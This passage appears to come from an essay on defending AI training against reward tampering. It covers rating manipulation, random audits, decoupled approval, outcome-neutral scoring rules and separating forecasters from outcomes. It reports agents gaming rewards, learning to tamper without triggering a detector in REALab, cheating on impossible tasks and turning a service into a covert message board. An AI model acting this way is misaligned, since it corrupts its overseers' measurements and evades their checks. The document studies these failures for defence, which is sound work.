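Many useful measures are neither safe nor hopeless, and a developer may want to give them some weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much. One of their examples is a shopping site that ranks products by customer ratings, which sellers can inflate with fake reviews. In their model, a product's displayed rating is:

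***x* = *η* + *mβγ***

Here *η* is the rating from genuine customers, *γ* is the seller's skill at faking ratings or willingness to fake them, *m* is how easy ratings are to fake in general, and *β* is the weight the site gives to ratings. Sellers fake more when *β* is higher because they have more to gain.

Faking ratings destroys information because some sellers do it more than others, so the site can't tell whether a high rating comes from a good product or a dishonest seller. If every seller inflated its ratings by the same amount, the site could subtract that amount.

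Suppose that when ratings get full weight (*β* = 1), faking varies between sellers as much as genuine quality does, and the two are unrelated. A naive site gives ratings full weight because it sees that honest ratings match quality perfectly. By the paper's formula, even after the site corrects for the average amount of faking, its average squared error is 1, the same as if it ignored ratings altogether.

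A more careful site keeps collecting new data and adjusting the weight until the weight matches the data it produces. The weight settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.317. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, and reduces the error to 0.289. This is because a weight slightly below 0.68 does almost no direct harm and immediately reduces faking.

Sellers fake less when the weight is 0.59, so the ratings become more reliable, and a fresh analysis would then give a weight of 0.74. The site has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway, because raising it would bring the fakes back. Frankel and Kartik therefore describe the best policy as a commitment. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how the weights fall as faking gets easier.

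| Spread of faking at full weight, relative to spread of genuine quality | Weight after repeated adjustment | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

In the second row, most of the improvement comes from noticing the manipulation at all. Committing to the lower weight reduces the remaining error by only about 9%, although Frankel and Kartik show that the benefit can be much larger when sellers of good products fake less.

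An AI developer can make the same mistake. If a customer rating has a small weight in the reward, the agent has little reason to manipulate it, and the rating will probably track quality well, but that is weak evidence that it would still do so with a larger weight. The exact figures don't apply here, because the model assumes that faking becomes steadily harder. An agent with an exploit that takes no effort may use it at almost any weight. The model also concerns a designer who wants accurate estimates, whereas a developer wants to improve the agent's work as well.

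### Audit at random and reward afterwards

An audit can find tampering that an ordinary score misses, but it is usually too expensive to do every time. Suppose the developer audits a share *a* of results at random, and each audit of a corrupted result exposes the tampering with probability *s*. An exposed agent loses its reward *R* and a further penalty *F*. If tampering otherwise always works, honest work succeeds with probability *h*, and neither has other costs, tampering is unprofitable when:

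***a* > (1 − *h*)*R* / [*s*(*R* + *F*)]**

With a reward of 10, a 20% chance of honest success and audits that expose 80% of tampering, the developer needs these audit rates:

| Penalty beyond losing the reward | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 90 | 10% |

For a person, *F* might be a fine, but for a model in training it is the number of points the developer subtracts from the attempt's reward. The developer can make *F* as large as it likes, but a model learns slowly from very large penalties with very few audits, as the earlier example of a 0.03% chance of punishment showed. Penalties also reduce the reward for honest work if some audited honest attempts are wrongly flagged as tampering. If this happens to 5% of them, then with a penalty of 30 and an audit rate of 25%, honest work loses about 0.4 points per attempt, a fifth of its average reward.

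The formula assumes that *s* stays the same, but an agent can learn to get past the auditor. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind simulation in which an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks represents its reward. The agent can tamper with the reward by moving the blocks. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise this tampering. It caught every episode in which an agent trained without it tampered. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for each alarm the detector raised. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for agents trained without any detector. It had learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without raising an alarm.

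A developer should keep some audits entirely out of training. If these find much more tampering than the audits that affect the reward, the agent has probably learned to evade the audits it was trained on. The audits kept out of training should also use different methods from the ones that affect the reward.

Some audits are expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI trading firm that alters the program that calculates its profit. The books might then show assets worth $1 million that would sell for $10. The only sure way to check is to sell the assets, which no firm wants to do often.

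The developer should also wait for the audit before giving the reward, because it is hard to take one lesson out of a trained model. The usual remedy would be to go back to an earlier saved version and repeat the training. FutureWorld already stores each attempt and attaches its reward a day later, so it could wait longer. Two weeks would have covered the time between the first Paris spike and Polymarket's change of station. Amazon's fake reviews would need much longer, because the site was slow to delete them. However, the model keeps changing during the wait, so old attempts become less useful for training it.

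### Separate the feedback from the action

Designers can also arrange the feedback so that an agent gains nothing by tampering, even if nobody detects it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, when an action corrupts the score, training credits that action with the corrupted score. Uesato and colleagues prevent this with a method they call decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

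Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates at 5, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 100 to the next rating.

| What the agent does | Rating it sees for working | Rating it sees for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 5 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 105 | 100 |

Ordinary training compares the 5 for working with the 100 for pressing the button, so it reinforces pressing. Under decoupled approval, the agent may see any of the four numbers, but working gets 5 more than pressing in both rows. The extra 100 adds noise without favouring either action, so on average training moves the agent towards working.

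In the apple-collecting task, agents with ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes and earned a true score of 1.0. With the better version of decoupled approval, agents tampered in 6% of episodes and scored 13.7. An agent with an incorruptible reward had a similar score of 14.8, and it also tampered in 6% of episodes because it sometimes knocked the blocks by accident. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

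Decoupling explains the smaller part of this improvement. Without decoupling, agents that received approval for the action they took tampered in 18% of episodes and scored 13.4. They tampered only when they happened to come close to the blocks, because each action was rated on its own and they had no reason to plan ahead for tampering.

Decoupled approval also needs a supervisor who can rate an action without waiting for its result. In the experiment, the supervisor was a program that had already mastered the task. Rating actions this way is the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid, so a developer who uses the method gives up part of the appeal of measured results.

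The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. A capable agent might persuade the supervisor that pressing the button is good, which would raise one rating but not the other. Everitt and colleagues later included feedback about hypothetical situations among several design principles meant to remove the incentive to tamper, however capable the agent becomes. These guarantees depend on assumptions about what the agent can influence.

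A simpler way to separate a forecasting agent from the outcomes it is rewarded on is to train it on questions that have already been resolved. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent has little or no opportunity to tamper when it learns only from data collected before it acts. This applies to resolved questions as long as the agent can't reach the stored record.

### Keep forecasters away from the outcome

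A forecaster paid for accuracy can profit by making the forecast come true. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism and a company's internal market on a product launch could encourage sabotage. They look for scoring rules that reward honest forecasts without giving anyone a reason to harm the organisation that pays for the forecasts.

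The squared-error reward shows the idea. An employee who gives a launch a 10% chance loses 0.81 points if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so sabotage gains 0.80. For a forecast of *p*, the gain from sabotage is:

(1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*

This is never more than 1. If the company adds a bonus of 1 point whenever the launch succeeds, no forecaster can gain by preventing it. The bonus doesn't depend on *p*, so the honest forecast is still the best one.

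*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extends this to workers who can affect the completion time they help to predict. If the team predicts ten days and the worker could finish in seven, a reward for accuracy alone encourages the worker to wait until day ten. Bacon and colleagues add a payment that falls with each extra day by more than the worker could gain from better accuracy.

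Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of such rules relative to an ordinary mechanism grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This matters to a company that pays forecasters in cash, but much less to an AI developer, whose reward points cost nothing.

The bonus also requires a preferred outcome, which is a more serious limitation for AI training. A developer training a weather forecaster doesn't care whether Dallas reaches 84°F and only wants the agent to leave the thermometer alone. A rule that removed every incentive to change the result in either direction would have to give the same score whether or not the event happened, so it couldn't reward accuracy. For most forecasting questions, no scoring rule can solve this problem, so the developer has to limit what the agent can do.

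Some forecasts change events just by being made. For example, a warning that a bank will fail may start a run on it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that ordinary rules for scoring accuracy can encourage experts to exploit this influence, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this problem.

A forecaster may also mislead a decision-maker into choosing an option whose result is easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a remedy that resembles a stake limit. The forecaster's main reward depends on how well the chosen option turns out, with a smaller reward for accuracy. If the best option is worth at least 5 points more than any other, an accuracy reward of less than 5 points can't make up for recommending a worse one. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules*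 instead proposes making forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss, which removes their incentive to influence the decision. But an agent that secretly bribed a tennis player would still forecast the match better than its rival, so competition doesn't remove the incentive to fix events.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) shows how strict the separation may have to be. In its model, Alice and Bob each have some private information about a question, and each will vote on it. A contract pays the average of the two votes, so it pays 1 if both vote yes and a half if they disagree. Before the vote, Alice can trade the contract, and then Bob can if he turns up.

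The starting price is 0.5. If Alice expects Bob to trade, she raises it to 0.75 and votes yes. Under a squared-error version of the market, Bob then does equally well by raising the price to 1 and voting yes, or by returning it to 0.5 and voting no. If Alice raised the price above 0.75, Bob would do better by voting no, so 0.75 is the highest she can go while keeping his cooperation. She gets three quarters of their combined profit and he gets one quarter. The final price matches the vote perfectly, but Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows.

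If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price becomes informative. In one of the paper's examples, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours yes. Her price is informative only if Bob has more than about a 95% chance of staying out of the market. The model has just two people with equal power over the result, so that figure would be different in a large election. The model more closely matches a small group of AI agents, some of which forecast a project's outcome while others work on the project.

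A developer should train such agents separately, without a shared reward. The forecaster should have search tools but no way to send messages or money. An instruction is not enough to cut off communication, since the ExploitGym agents turned an ordinary internal service into a message board.

### Appeals and checkers that learn

The Hugging Face attack has prompted proposals that would make training more like a court system. An agent with an impossible task could appeal instead of cheating. It would have to attach checkable evidence, such as proof that a necessary file is missing, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed.

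The developer could score that probability with the squared-error rule. If an agent files an appeal with a 5% chance of success, it loses 0.77 points on average by claiming the chance is 90%, and 0.05 by admitting it is 5%. An agent might then avoid all penalties by never appealing, so the developer would also ask for the probability at random moments, including on tasks already known to be impossible.

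Rewarding valid appeals reduces how often a developer has to audit. Suppose tampering earns 10 points if it goes undetected and loses 10 if it is exposed, and audits expose 80% of tampering. On an impossible task, the developer has to audit more than 62.5% of results to make tampering worse than doing nothing. If a valid appeal earns 3 points, the required rate falls to about 44%.

Another proposal is to replace fixed checking programs with a checker that learns. It would keep an archive of earlier tricks and write new tests based on them, so an agent couldn't pass by learning one set of tests. A checker trained to find faults might start failing honest work because of strained readings of the instructions, so the agent would need a right to appeal against the checker as well. Expensive random audits would continue even when neither the agent nor the checker found a problem, since both could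 miss the same one.

Nobody has tested this whole system, and its supporters don't expect it to hold against unlimited optimisation. As agents take on longer tasks with more tools, the number of possible exploits grows faster than people can block them. An agent can also get endless feedback by trying things and seeing what earns reward, while the checker depends on people to judge the difficult cases, and they can judge only so many. On this view, developers who patch exploits one by one are working against agents that get better at finding new ones every year.

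REALab's detector is a small example of a patch that failed this way. The argument applies most strongly to defences that have to recognise a trick, including audits and checkers that learn. Stake limits are vulnerable too, because an undiscovered exploit may make tampering far easier than the developer thinks. Removing the agent's access to the outcome is more robust, because the developer doesn't have to foresee the trick. A forecasting agent that learns only from settled questions can't bribe a player or heat a sensor to change the answers, however clever it becomes. This doesn't work for an agent whose job is to change the outcome, such as one that runs a shop and is rewarded for profit.
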